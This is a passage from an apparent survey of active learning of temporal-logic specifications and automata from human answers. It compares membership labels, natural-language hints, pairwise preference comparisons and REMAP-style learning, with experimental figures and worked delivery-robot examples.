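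The random traces add work for a person, who has to watch and judge them like any others. They may also be less useful outside a benchmark. A random trace has a fair chance of satisfying F a, but it would almost never match a ten-step delivery pattern, and none of the 36 targets is like that.

Roy and Huang also helped the learner in a way no real owner could, by setting the size limit to one more than the target's actual size. They name this as a limitation. A lower limit may exclude the target from the class, while a much higher one makes the computation impractical and gives the learner more candidates to rule out.

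### Which rival to compare first

The learner can choose its next rival in several ways. By default, it takes the smallest formula first. A "semantic" order estimates how differently two formulas behave by counting their disagreements on 200 sample traces, and it can put either the closest or the farthest rival first. A "split" order puts first the rival whose distinguishing trace divides the version space most evenly. If n of the |V| remaining candidates accept that trace, the learner ranks the rival by |2n − |V||, which is zero for an even split.

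The order of the rivals matters mainly when the learner doesn't compare its hypothesis with all of them. Roy and Huang also tried a version that compares the hypothesis with only the three highest-ranked rivals and stops if none of them leads to a question.

| Order of rivals | Labels when comparing all (free / environments) | Successful runs when comparing three (free, of 100) | Successful runs when comparing three (environments, of 80) |
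|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest first | 16.2 / 12.5 | 92 | 40 |
| Closest first | 15.9 / 12.2 | 64 | 40 |
| Farthest first | 16.1 / 12.5 | 100 | 41 |
| Most even split | 15.7 / 12.4 | 100 | 64 |

Every failed run stopped because the three rivals on the list were all equivalent to the hypothesis, or indistinguishable from it in that environment, while a real alternative ranked lower. Putting the closest rivals first makes this likely, since the closest formula is the same rule written differently. The problem is worse in the environments, where many formulas with different meanings agree on everything the robot can do. In the office world, for example, any formula that requires the robot to start in a marked cell is false, because the robot never starts in one. With the smallest-first order, only 5 of the 35 office runs succeeded.

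A learner that compares everything has to discard about 300 such rivals per environment run, but discarding them takes no work from the teacher. On average, this learner asked at most 2.5 more questions than the version with three rivals on free traces, and at most 3.8 more in the environments. The running time was almost the same. At these sizes, the three-rival shortcut saves very little and often gives the wrong formula.

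### Letting the teacher explain

A label shows that a trace is unacceptable but not why, though the owner usually knows. Roy and Huang therefore let the learner ask for hints in ordinary language. At the first level, it asks about general kinds of problem: something that should not happen, something required that is missing, events in the wrong order, an unfinished task, and something that happens too often or too rarely. At the second level, it asks for the requirement itself, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery", which a person or program must then translate into a formula.

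A hint is correct if every acceptable trace satisfies it, even if it doesn't describe the whole rule. For example, H2 is a correct hint for the stricter delivery rule that forbids a second pickup before a delivery, because any robot that follows that rule also follows H2.

In their robot example, the owner's rule is this stricter one, and the learner starts with two labelled traces. The owner accepts p;d and rejects a single step with both a pickup and a delivery. The owner then explains that the object should be delivered after a pickup, which becomes the hint G(p → F d). Later the learner has to choose between the correct rule and G(p → FX d), which requires a delivery at some later step after each pickup. It asks about p;p;d, and the owner rejects it, which rules out G(p → FX d). The run takes 16 labels with the hint and 20 without it.

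The learner can use a hint to rank the rival formulas, so that those resembling the hint come first, or to prune them, so that it searches only the formulas that fit the hint and widens the search only if none of them agrees with the labels. Ranking with correct hints hardly changed the number of labels needed. Pruning with first-level hints cut the mean number of labels from 16.2 to 14.6 on free traces and from 12.5 to 10.5 (16%) in the environments. It also cut the number of formulas generated by about a fifth. For targets with a suitable second-level hint, pruning with that hint saved about two labels.

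Two labels is a small benefit for a person who must answer several general questions and perhaps formulate a requirement. The simulated teacher also gave unusually good hints. At the second level, it chose the strongest correct requirement from a list of templates.

Wrong hints do no lasting harm if the learner uses them only to rank formulas, because the target stays on the list. All 180 runs with wrong ranking hints still succeeded. But when the learner used hints to prune the list, a wrong first-level hint reduced the success rate to 74% on free traces and 54% in the environments, and a wrong second-level hint reduced it to 58% on free traces. The learner goes wrong when some formula in the narrowed set fits all the labels. It then asks only about traces that separate members of that set, and may never ask about one that would rule them all out. It also asks fewer questions (8.8 labels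 on average in the environments), so a failure looks like a quick success.

Some of these failures would not matter to an owner. In one, the target was GF a, the wrong hint was F a, and the learner returned FG a, which differs from the target only on the empty trace. Even so, using a hint for ranking seems safer if the person giving it might be mistaken, though ranking helped very little in these experiments when the learner compared every rival.

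Roy and Huang assume that the owner's words are translated correctly into a formula, and did not test this. Gupta, Komp and colleagues (2024) report a mistranslation in *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations*. They gave ChatGPT 4.0, now an old model, the description of a rule that should "always" hold when a user logs in. The formula it produced began with F instead of G, so the rule had to hold at least once rather than always. This mistake would be harmless in a hint. If the intended rule is the same formula with G in front, every acceptable trace with at least one step also satisfies the F version, so the hint is correct but rules out very little. A mistranslation that is too strict is dangerous because pruning can then exclude the target formula.

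### What earlier learners asked of people

Researchers were asking people to judge generated behaviours before they applied the technique to temporal logic. Dupont, Lambeau and colleagues (2008), in *The QSM Algorithm and Its Application to Software Behavior Model Induction*, used it to work out what a planned piece of software should do. Like Roy and Huang, they thought it unrealistic to expect an end user to answer equivalence queries. In their method, the user supplies a few scenarios, typically fewer than ten, and the learner builds an automaton that accepts exactly the good ones. The learner then merges states, which makes the automaton accept more scenarios, and asks the user to classify new scenarios that it generates as it merges.

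One example is a train whose doors must stay closed while it moves. The user sees a scenario whose first part is already known to be fine and judges whether the rest is a valid continuation. If only some of the rest is valid, the user can mark where it goes wrong, which gives the learner more information than a plain "no". General facts about the domain, including the rule about the doors, further reduce the number of questions. The targets in the standard test cases had up to 23 states.

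But the automata that Dupont and colleagues learn have only accepting states, so every beginning of an acceptable scenario is acceptable too. This restriction suits rules about what must never happen, but it excludes all four readings of the delivery instruction, because each accepts a trace with an unacceptable beginning. For instance, H2 accepts p;d but rejects its beginning, p.

The first active learner for LTLf formulas that Roy and Huang compare with theirs does rely on equivalence queries. In *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, Camacho and McIlraith (2019) use a SAT solver to find a smallest formula that fits the examples, then propose it to the teacher. If the teacher gives a counterexample, they add it to the examples and run the solver again. They show that the number of queries needed is at most exponential in the size of the formula, compared with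 doubly exponential for L*.

In practice the numbers were much smaller. For six simple targets, such as p U q, the learner needed 5 to 11 examples, while the smallest sets of examples that identify the corresponding DFAs contained 22 to 42. On a wider range of formulas, the number of examples grew linearly with size, and the computation became noticeably harder above size eight. However, the teacher in these tests was a program that compared each guess with the target formula, so the 5 to 11 examples are not comparable with Roy and Huang's 16 labels.

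*Active Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Linard and Tumova, 2020) applies the same pattern to STL. Its learner grows a decision tree, generates signals to ask about, and checks the tree by measuring its distance from the target. Roy and Huang note that experiments support the learner's convergence, but there is no proof. The answers come from a system under test, not a person. KTH's *Master Thesis Proposal* later suggested a student project to add a human expert and measure whether the expert helps.

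LtlTalk (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020, *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*) is the system closest to Roy and Huang's in what users have to do. Its users command a robot on a grid of wet and dry tiles. The user types a command, such as "take one red item from (7,4)", and demonstrates it once. LtlTalk looks for a few formulas that fit the demonstration and resemble the wording of the command. It then shows the user behaviours that some of the most likely formulas allow and others forbid. In this example, the robot first picks up a green triangle. The user rejects that, which rules out "one item of any colour". Next the robot takes one of two red items without crossing water. The user accepts, which rules out both "every red item" and a formula that requires a wet tile first, leaving one candidate.

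One demonstration normally leaves far too many possible formulas, since it contains no examples of failure. Gavran and colleagues get them by assuming that people do not demonstrate more than they need to. If the first half had been enough, the user would have stopped there, so every shorter beginning of the demonstration counts as unacceptable. Likewise, if the user picked up two items, picking up only one counts as unacceptable.

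On ten tasks with five runs each, LtlTalk found the intended formula in 38 of 50 runs, after 2.4 questions on average. Most of this success came from the extra information. Only 9 runs succeeded without the wording of the command, and only 16 without the assumption that demonstrations are no longer than necessary. The questions also helped, since the intended formula ranked first in only 15 runs before the user answered any.

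LtlTalk asked few questions because it considered only five candidate formulas per run, but this meant it could not guarantee finding the right one. If the right formula was not among the five, the user's answers could not recover it. For the command "get one item from (1,2) and one from (3,1)", it produced a formula that required the robot to visit the places in that order, although the intended formula allows either order. This happened even after Gavran and colleagues raised the size limit enough to include the right formula. A second demonstration solved the problem.

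LtlTalk also suggests that the finding that enumeration is faster than a solver may not always hold. When Gavran and colleagues ran an enumerator for 20 seconds instead, its candidates included the intended formula for only four of the ten tasks, or five when the wording guided the search. In their world, picking up one red circle can make six propositions true, whereas Roy and Huang's targets use two or three propositions. More propositions mean far more formulas of each size. A solver that only has to find five candidates also doesn't have to rule out all the others, and ruling out formulas is what slowed the solver in Roy and Huang's tests.

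Later systems also combine words and demonstrations. *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) applies this combination to STL and adds clarifying questions to the user. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues use a language model to help learn DFAs in *Learning Automata from Demonstrations, Examples, and Natural Language*. There is still no evidence from people for the two learners that come closest to questioning an ordinary owner. Gavran and colleagues report no study with human participants, and Roy and Huang leave human users and mistaken labels to future work.

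## What does a preference between two behaviours add?

Roy and Huang's learner queries one trace at a time. Shah and colleagues add preference queries so that comparisons can replace some labels, even if this means more queries overall.

### From a preference to a verdict

The notation x ≤ y means that the owner likes trace y at least as much as trace x. Shah and colleagues require this order to be transitive, so x ≤ y and y ≤ z imply x ≤ z, but it need not rank every pair. The owner prefers y to x if x ≤ y holds and y ≤ x does not. If both hold, the owner likes the two traces equally, and if neither holds, the owner cannot compare them.

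For a formula φ, let φ(x) be 1 if φ accepts x and 0 if it rejects x. The order is membership-respecting for φ if

x ≤ y implies φ(x) ≤ φ(y).

The inequality on the right fails only when φ accepts x and rejects y. So if the owner prefers y to x and x is acceptable, y is acceptable too. Equivalently, if y is unacceptable, so is x. If the owner finds x and y equally good, the rule applies in both directions, so both must get the same verdict.

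The learner uses this rule to refute candidates. Suppose it asks the owner to compare p;d;p with d. Of the four readings of "it should deliver what it picks up", H1 accepts both traces, H2 and H4 accept only d, and H3 accepts only p;d;p.

| Owner's answer | Refuted | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| prefers p;d;p | H2, H4 | H1, H3 |
| prefers d | H3 | H1, H2, H4 |
| equally good | H2, H3, H4 | H1 |
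| cannot compare | none | all four |

A label for p;d;p would leave two candidates whatever the answer. The comparison can leave one to four, and the number depends on more than the target. If the owner's rule is H1, both rounds are acceptable and the owner may prefer either, so whether the learner drops one candidate or two depends on the owner's taste.

"Equally good" is the most informative answer in the table and "cannot compare" gives no information, but a person might shrug to mean either. If an owner whose rule is H4 shrugs and the software records a tie, the learner discards H4. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) gives an example in which the two answers clearly differ. The supervisor of a pollinating robot most wants it to start with tulips and then visit another kind of flower. Visiting only tulips is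 less good, and so is visiting two kinds of flower but starting with daisies or orchids. The supervisor cannot rank these two outcomes, which is a weaker statement than calling them equal.

Comparisons easily separate some pairs of candidates. H2 accepts d and rejects p;d;p, while H3 does the reverse, so any answer about these two traces except "cannot compare" refutes at least one of them. The same approach works whenever each candidate accepts some trace that the other rejects. H2 accepts everything that H4 accepts, so a comparison might still separate those two, but a label for the idle robot certainly will. Every preference order is consistent with both the formula that accepts all traces and the one that accepts none, so no comparison can refute either. The learner therefore asks for labels as well.

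The two kinds of answer are also more informative together. Suppose the owner has ranked seven rounds from worst to best. If the owner accepts the middle one, the three better rounds must also be acceptable, and if the owner rejects it, the three worse rounds must also be unacceptable. The learner can work out all seven verdicts from three labels by always asking about the middle of the rounds that remain undecided.

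### Finding candidates that fit both kinds of answer

In outline, Shah and colleagues' learner repeatedly asks for a label or a comparison and removes the candidate automata that contradict the answer, until one is left. The hard part is representing the candidates, because there are far too many to list.

For DFAs, Shah and colleagues use a SAT solver and extend an existing encoding for labelled traces. The encoding arranges the traces in a tree, where traces with the same beginning share a branch. The solver then assigns one of n states to each point in the tree, so that points with the same state behave alike from there on. Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto (2016) had made this encoding faster by having the solver number the states in a fixed search order, so that it doesn't examine the same machine again under a different numbering.

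Two groups of variables matter for preferences. The variable x(v, i) is true if trace v ends in state i, and z(i) is true if state i is accepting. If the owner prefers v to w, the learner adds this constraint for every pair of states i and j:

x(w, j) ∧ x(v, i) → (z(j) → z(i))

If the worse trace ends in an accepting state j and the better one ends in state i, then i must also be accepting. For a machine with n states, one preference adds at most n² such constraints, which is few when n is small.

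The two-state machine for H2 illustrates the constraint. On p;d;p it ends in "owing", which is not an accepting state, and on d it ends in "clear", which is. If the owner prefers p;d;p to d, the constraint requires "owing" to be accepting if "clear" is, so the solver can no longer return this machine. It could still return a machine with the same transitions and both states accepting, which only a label can rule out because it accepts everything.

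The solver starts with the smallest machines and moves to larger ones when none fits. Since there is no largest DFA, the learner also needs equivalence queries to find out whether it can stop.

### Choosing the next question

The number of possible questions grows quickly once pairs count. The delivery robot has 84 traces of one to three steps, and so 84 possible labels but 3,486 possible comparisons. Shah and colleagues therefore consider only a small sample in each round:

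1. The learner takes two candidates that fit all the answers so far.
2. It collects up to four traces, including at least one on which the two candidates disagree.
3. From these it picks the trace whose label would leave the fewest candidates in the worst case, and the pair of traces whose comparison would do so.
4. It asks one of these two questions.

The last step depends on how much the teacher minds each kind of question. Shah and colleagues assign a price a to a label and b to a comparison, so the total cost of a run is

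a × (number of labels) + b × (number of comparisons).

The learner cannot minimize this total directly because the answers are not available in advance. Instead, it gives each question a loss equal to the question's price divided by the higher of the two prices, multiplied by the fraction of candidates that remain after the answer.

For instance, suppose the four readings are the only candidates. In the worst case, a label for p;d;p leaves half of them, and a comparison of p;d;p with d leaves three-quarters, ignoring the answer "cannot compare". If a label and a comparison take equal effort, the losses are 0.5 and 0.75, so the label is better. If a label takes twice as much effort as a comparison, the losses are 0.5 and 0.375, so the comparison is better.

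The worst case can be misleading, since comparisons are far more useful with a teacher who has strong opinions about every pair than with one who can rank almost nothing. Shah and colleagues treat the choice of question as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler learns by playing which of several slot machines pays best. They use two rules to score questions. The pessimistic rule scores each question by its worst answer, excluding "cannot compare", which never makes progress. The historical rule scores each kind of question by its average loss so far. A standard bandit algorithm picks one of the rules at random, giving more weight to the one that has done better, and then picks the question at random according to that rule's scores.

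The algorithm guarantees that the total loss will not be much higher than if the learner had followed a single rule throughout. Shah and colleagues also prove that if the target is in the class, the learner finds it after finitely many questions with probability one. The proof assumes only that every round has some chance of producing a useful label, and it does not limit the number of questions.

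The definition of the loss seems to be a weak point. Suppose a label takes eight times as much effort as a comparison. A comparison that rules out nothing then has a loss of 1/8, while a label that rules out half the candidates has a loss of 1/2. The useless comparison therefore scores better, and a label must rule out more than seven-eighths of the candidates to beat it. Shah and colleagues want the historical rule to move the learner towards labels when most comparisons turn out to be useless, but at this ratio it would usually keep selecting comparisons.

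### Between no help and an exponential saving

How many labels comparisons can save depends almost entirely on the teacher's preferences. If the teacher answers "cannot compare" every time, the order is still membership-respecting, but the learner needs as many labels as it would without comparisons.

At the other extreme, comparisons can solve the problem that defeated membership queries, which was to find a fixed pattern of deliveries over the first k steps. Suppose the owner prefers whichever trace follows the pattern for longer, and the learner knows this. With k = 3 and the pattern "delivery, no delivery, delivery", three comparisons are enough:

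- The learner compares d with an idle step. The owner prefers d, so the pattern starts with a delivery.
- It compares d;d with d followed by an idle step. The owner prefers the second trace, so the next step has no delivery.
- It extends that trace by a delivery in one version and by an idle step in the other. The owner prefers the delivery, which completes the pattern.

In general, k comparisons can replace up to 2ᵏ − 1 labels, so for ten steps, 10 comparisons can replace up to 1,023 labels. Each comparison is like the click of a faulty combination lock that clicks after each correct digit, which lets a thief find the digits one by one.

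This saving depends on the learner knowing what the preferences mean. If it knows only that they are membership-respecting, the same ten answers rule out just one of the 1,024 candidates. The first nine comparisons involve traces of fewer than ten steps, which every candidate rejects, so they rule out nothing. The tenth compares two full-length traces, and the owner's preference rules out only the pattern that the worse one follows. A learner with no further knowledge could find the owner's favourite by holding a knockout tournament among all 1,024 full-length traces, but that takes 1,023 comparisons, as many questions as with labels.

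*Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar dependence for another kind of rich answer, in which the teacher labels an example and adds a second one with the opposite label. Suppose the target is a cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1. If the learner knows that the teacher always adds the nearest such example, one question reveals the cut-off exactly. If the teacher may add any such example within a chosen distance, the learner needs about as many questions as with labels alone, a number that grows with the logarithm of the precision required.

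### What comparisons do for classifiers

Research on classifiers, which sort examples into two groups, usually assumes a much closer link between preferences and labels. In *Active classification with comparison queries*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017) suppose that each example has a hidden score. For example, a person likes a film if its score is above zero, and prefers whichever of two films has the higher score. Such a preference is membership-respecting, but the assumption is demanding because the same score must determine both the labels and the ranking.

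Suppose that two numbers describe each of n examples, so we can draw them as points on a plane, and that a straight line separates the good points from the bad ones. In the worst case, a learner that can only ask for labels must ask about essentially every point. With comparisons, which reveal which of two points on the same side is closer to the line, the expected number of questions is proportional to log n. The method of Kane and colleagues works in rounds:

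1. The learner asks for the labels of 30 randomly chosen points.
2. It uses at most 30 comparisons to find the good point and the bad point closest to the line.
3. It draws a cone from the closest good point, bounded by the two outermost directions from there to the other good points in the sample. Everything inside this cone must be good. A cone from the closest bad point contains only bad points.
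4. It drops all the points in the two cones and repeats the process with the rest.

With probability at least one half, a round settles at least half of the remaining points.

The saving can disappear when three or more numbers describe each example. Kane and colleagues construct cases in which the learner again needs a number of questions proportional to n. At most one of the n points is good, and the points have the same order under every possible target. The owner's comparisons are therefore the same whatever the target is, and cannot help to identify it. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) shows that comparisons remain very effective, however, if the examples come from a distribution that meets some fairly weak conditions.

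Kane and colleagues also find that comparisons greatly reduce the number of questions when the examples have short descriptions. For instance, N yes-or-no features can describe 2ᴺ different examples. If the target adds up weights for the features and accepts any total above a threshold, the learner can find all 2ᴺ labels with about N² questions, ignoring logarithmic factors. With labels alone, the number of questions is exponential in N.

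*Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) presents a simpler method that doesn't need this geometry. It first sorts the examples by comparing them, then uses labels to find the point in the ranking where the examples change from bad to good. The number of labels no longer depends on how complicated the target is. Ranking the robot's seven rounds and labelling three of them uses the same idea.

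The owner can give so few labels because they first make many comparisons. Even an ideal method needs about 8,500 comparisons in the worst case to sort 1,000 recordings. About ten labels, instead of 1,000, then settle the verdicts on all of them. Each label saved takes between eight and nine comparisons, so the owner might reasonably prefer to label everything. A learner that can draw conclusions about traces it has not shown, as Shah and colleagues' can, should need fewer comparisons, but only experiments can show how many.

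### The drying rule and a question for car passengers

In Shah and colleagues' main experiment, the robot learns a DFA for the rule that, after crossing water, it must dry off before recharging. The teacher is a program that compares behaviours using a randomly generated membership-respecting order and returns "cannot compare" for about one comparison in ten. Each comparison has a cost of 1, and each label has a cost of 1, 2, 4 or 8.

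As the penalty for requesting a label increased, the learner asked for fewer labels and more comparisons. When the penalty doubled, it added an average of 2.03 comparisons for each label it gave up. By this measure, the exchange is worthwhile if a label is more than about twice as much trouble as a comparison.

A version of L* needed 11 labels and two equivalence queries for the same task. With each label given a weight of 4, Shah and colleagues' learner needed fewer than 11 labels and also two equivalence queries, but it asked more questions in total. This is a respectable result for a learner that, unlike L*, is not designed specifically for DFAs. Shah and colleagues suggest combining the two by letting L* propose the labels.

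To test the method beyond automata, Shah and colleagues imagine a car that must learn how long its passenger is willing to travel and how close it may come to other cars. A target is a pair of limits, and a behaviour that is acceptable under one pair remains acceptable if the passenger allows more time or a smaller distance. Over 100 random targets, the learner used about 2.4 extra comparisons for each label it avoided. At low label prices, however, allowing comparisons sometimes increased the number of labels. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the learner looking only one question ahead, so that it can miss good labels, and to their having tuned it for much higher label prices.

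### What a saved label costs

Their experiments on the Tomita languages show how much the exchange rate varies. These languages are seven simple rules about strings of 0s and 1s, which Tomita introduced in 1982 to test a method for finding automata. Researchers still use them, for instance to test language models in *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025). Language 4 accepts strings that never have more than two 0s in a row, language 5 accepts strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, and language 7 accepts strings made of a block of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, where any block may be empty.

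Shah and colleagues designed the preference order for these tests by hand to make comparisons more informative. The simulated teacher prefers every acceptable string to every unacceptable one. Of two unacceptable strings, it prefers the one that took longer to become impossible to repair. If both can still be repaired, it prefers the one with the longer acceptable beginning. Of two acceptable strings, it prefers the one that stays acceptable under more of the four possible two-step continuations.

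The table gives averages over 20 runs for a label price of 8. The last column shows the number of comparisons per label saved. Adding comparisons reduces the total cost only if a label costs more than that many comparisons.

| Language | Labels, no comparisons | Labels, with comparisons | Comparisons | Labels saved | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
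| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 9.8 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 6.5 | 12.1 |

Comparisons clearly help with language 5. The learner needs 7.2 fewer labels and uses 9.1 comparisons, so if a label counts as much as 8 comparisons, the total falls from 91.2 to 42.7. For language 4 it saves more labels but uses 84.3 comparisons, and the total rises slightly, from 132.8 to 138.7. For language 7 the total rises more, from 149.6 to 176.3. Languages 4 and 7 need the most labels when there are no comparisons, so a tired teacher would most want help with them.

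The same calculation is less favourable at the other prices. If a label and a comparison cost the same, adding comparisons raises the total cost for all seven languages. It lowers the cost for two languages (3 and 5) at a label price of 2, for four languages at a price of 4, and for five at a price of 8. For languages 4 and 7, the total cost would have been lower at every price if the learner had never asked for a comparison. It could always have asked only for labels, so the extra cost comes from how it chooses its questions. The loss that favours low-cost but useless comparisons may be part of the reason.

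The languages also differ in how evenly they divide the strings. According to *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), languages 5 and 6 have similar numbers of acceptable and unacceptable strings, 1, 2 and 7 are very uneven, and 3 and 4 are in between. Break-even prices are low for the balanced languages and highest for an uneven one. This makes some sense, because a comparison between an acceptable and an unacceptable string has only one truthful preference, which refutes every candidate that classifies both strings the opposite way, and such pairs are rarer in an uneven language. But balance cannot be the whole explanation, because language 2 is uneven and has the second-lowest break-even price.

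It is not obvious what price would be realistic for a person. To compare two recordings, the owner may have to watch both, whereas a label requires only one. If watching time is the main burden, a comparison could easily cost more than a label, unless the owner has already seen one of the recordings. The method then has to rely on comparisons being easier or more accurate in some other way. The simulated teachers cannot help to settle this, because they answer both kinds of question instantly and, in these experiments, without mistakes. (The learner can also discard answers that contradict one another, which matters for teachers who do make them.)

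### Larger targets and the questions without a price

Shah and colleagues also tested how the number of comparisons needed to replace one label changes as the target grows. One series of tests generalizes language 4 to forbid longer runs of 0s, which takes a machine with more states. At a label weight of 8, the learner made 34.1 comparisons for the three-state target and 218.6 for the six-state target. For the six-state target, raising the label weight from 1 to 8 reduced the number of labels from 32.4 to 23.6 and added 184 comparisons, or about 21 for each label avoided.

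In another series, the rule depends only on whether the trace's length leaves a particular remainder when divided by k, which takes k states to represent. The learner did much better on these rules. Even with 40 states, the same change in weighting reduced the labels from 18.7 to 11.3 and added only 23.6 comparisons, or about three for each label avoided.

But these low numbers leave out equivalence queries, a third kind of question. The 40-state runs used 22.6 of them on average, about twice the number of labels used at a label price of 8. Shah and colleagues note that the counterexamples were highly informative in these tests, so the learner had less left to learn from the other questions. The simulated teacher produces a counterexample by comparing the learner's machine with the target and drawing a random trace on which they differ, which an owner with no written target cannot do.

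All the experiments on automata and on the car passenger used equivalence queries, which the cost formula does not include. This omission does not distort the break-even prices, because the number of equivalence queries was the same with and without comparisons. Comparisons therefore replaced only labels, and the learner still used the equivalence queries that Roy and Huang avoid. In practice, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, people often approximate these queries by testing the learned specification on sampled traces. A human teacher would have to label those traces in addition to providing the labels counted here.

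## Can preferences replace acceptability judgements altogether?

Comparisons can save labels, but on their own they cannot always identify a specification. Suppose the learner has narrowed the owner's rule down to two candidates: H2, which requires a delivery at or after every pickup, and the stricter delivery rule, which also forbids a second pickup before the delivery. Every round that satisfies the stricter rule also satisfies H2. Suppose too that the owner sees three levels of quality:

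- The best rounds satisfy both rules, as p;d does.
- The middle ones satisfy only H2, as p;p;d does.
- The worst satisfy neither, as p does.

The owner prefers any round to one from a lower level and finds rounds on the same level equally good. This order is membership-respecting for both candidates, because H2 accepts rounds on the middle level and above, while the stricter rule accepts only those above the middle level. The owner therefore gives the same answers whichever rule is the target. Even after comparing every pair of rounds, the learner could not tell whether collecting two parcels in a row is a fault or merely second best, but a single label for p;p;d would be enough to decide.

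The argument applies to any two candidates where one accepts everything the other does and more. Such pairs are common, because most rules have a stricter version. An owner with different tastes may still give answers that distinguish the two. For instance, an owner who finds p;p;d and p;d equally good rules out the stricter candidate. But the learner cannot count on having such an owner.

Very few labels may be enough, however. Repeatedly halving the ranking finds the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviours, as it did for the seven ranked rounds, and takes ⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉ labels for a ranking with k levels. Shah and colleagues' learner can ask for these labels, but a learner that never asks for any has to assume more about the owner's preferences.

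### REMAP and its assumption

Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023) make such an assumption in *Learning Reward Machines through Preference Queries over Sequences*. Their algorithm, REMAP, is a version of L* that replaces membership queries with comparisons.

REMAP was designed to learn reward machines. A reward machine is a finite automaton that outputs a number, the reward, at each step instead of a verdict at the end. Its states let the reward depend on what happened earlier. One for the delivery robot could have two states, "empty" and "carrying", with a pickup leading to "carrying" and a delivery leading back to "empty". The reward is 1 for a delivery made while carrying and 0 for everything else. If we consider only the last output on each trace, the machine classifies traces by that output. With the outputs 0 and 1, this is the same as rejecting or accepting each trace, so REMAP can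 learn DFAs too.

REMAP assumes that the teacher prefers the trace with the higher last output, and finds two traces equally good if their last outputs are the same. There are then exactly as many levels of preference as classes. For a specification, this means the owner is indifferent between any two acceptable rounds, and between any two unacceptable ones. One strict preference then reveals both verdicts, since the better round must be acceptable and the worse one unacceptable.

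The owner with three levels breaks this assumption. Preferring p;d to p;p;d and p;p;d to p requires three different outputs, and there are only two. The learner could allow a third output, but the preferences still wouldn't determine which of the three levels are acceptable, which was the original problem.

REMAP also uses equivalence queries. When the teacher rejects a proposed machine, they give a counterexample trace and its correct output. The teacher needs to state the output only if there are more than two classes, because with two it must be the one the machine didn't give. Each counterexample therefore contains an acceptability judgement, even though the learner never asks for one directly.

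Acceptability judgements are sometimes essential. If the target is a ten-step delivery pattern, the owner ranks all shorter traces equally, since all are unacceptable. The learner cannot tell from these ties alone whether it has seen only acceptable traces or only unacceptable ones.

### A small example, step by step

Hsiung and colleagues illustrate REMAP with a small language that we can read as a rule for the robot. The robot may idle for any number of steps (each written i) and must then make one delivery (d), which ends the round.

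1. The learner starts a symbolic observation table. It works like the table in L*, but each entry is a variable that stands for an unknown output. The learner begins with the trace with no steps, i and d, and asks the teacher to compare them.
2. The teacher finds the first two equally good and prefers d to both. The learner now applies unification, which means replacing variables that must be equal with a single one. The trace with no steps and i share the variable u, while d has its own variable v, with v > u.
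3. The row for d differs from the row for the trace with no steps, so the table is not closed. The learner adds d to the chosen histories and has the teacher compare d;i and d;d with the earlier traces. Both turn out to be as bad as i, so they receive u as well.
4. The table is now closed and consistent, and the learner reads off a machine with two states, whose outputs are still u and v. Hsiung and colleagues call this a symbolic hypothesis.
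5. A constraint solver looks for numbers that satisfy all the comparisons. The only outputs are 0 and 1, so v > u means that u is 0 and v is 1. The learner proposes the resulting machine.
6. The teacher rejects it and returns d;i;d, whose correct output is 0. The machine had forgotten the first delivery after the idle step. The learner adds the counterexample and its beginnings to the table.
7. The history with no steps and the history d;i now have equal rows, but a delivery is acceptable after one and not after the other. The learner adds "then d" as a column, asks for the missing comparisons and proposes a machine with three states. The teacher confirms it.

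The final table has three distinct rows, one for each state:

| History | then nothing | then d |
|---|---|---|
| no steps | u | v |
| d | v | u |
| d;i | u | u |

By the end, the table covers 14 different traces, and L* would have needed 14 labels to fill it. The learner could have filled it with 13 comparisons instead, by comparing each of the other traces with the trace with no steps, which is known to be unacceptable. "Equally good" would have meant unacceptable, and "better" would have meant acceptable. Under REMAP's assumption, a comparison with a known bad trace therefore gives the same information as a membership query. REMAP uses the more general method of sorting the traces because it must also handle machines with many outputs.

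### From 1,625 traces to a number of comparisons

Let n be the number of states in the smallest correct machine, k the number of possible outputs and m the length of the longest counterexample. Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP finds this machine with at most n + k − 1 equivalence queries. Each counterexample either leads to a machine with more states or determines the value of another output, and neither can happen indefinitely. For a fixed number of possible steps, the number of comparisons grows at most in proportion to mn² ln(mn²).

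For example, suppose a machine has five states, two outputs and four possible steps, and no counterexample has more than ten steps. The proof limits the number of counterexamples to six, which add at most 60 histories, and the learner may add five more itself. Each of these 65 histories also appears with each of the four possible next steps, which makes 325 rows. With at most five columns, the table can contain up to 1,625 traces. The limit for L* is 1,125, because L* needs at most four counterexamples.

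The number of comparisons depends on how the learner orders these traces. The first version of REMAP had the teacher compare every pair, which would take about 1.3 million comparisons for 1,625 traces. A later version, published as *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2025), sorts the traces with randomized quicksort instead, which takes about 19,000 comparisons on average if no two traces tie.

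But with only two outputs, nearly all the traces tie. Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on 14 tasks in two simulated grid worlds, OfficeWorld and CraftWorld. In one task, the robot must bring paper to a desk without running into an obstacle. The number of comparisons closely followed the curve 0.2114 N ln N, where N is the number of traces in the table. For 1,625 traces, the curve gives about 2,500 comparisons, far below the worst case. The ties are probably the main reason, because a sorting algorithm can set tied traces aside as soon as it finds them.

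L* requires exactly one label per trace, so at this size REMAP requires over 50% more questions. REMAP is worth using only if a comparison takes less than about two-thirds of the effort of a label. Either way, 2,500 questions are far too many for a person to answer.

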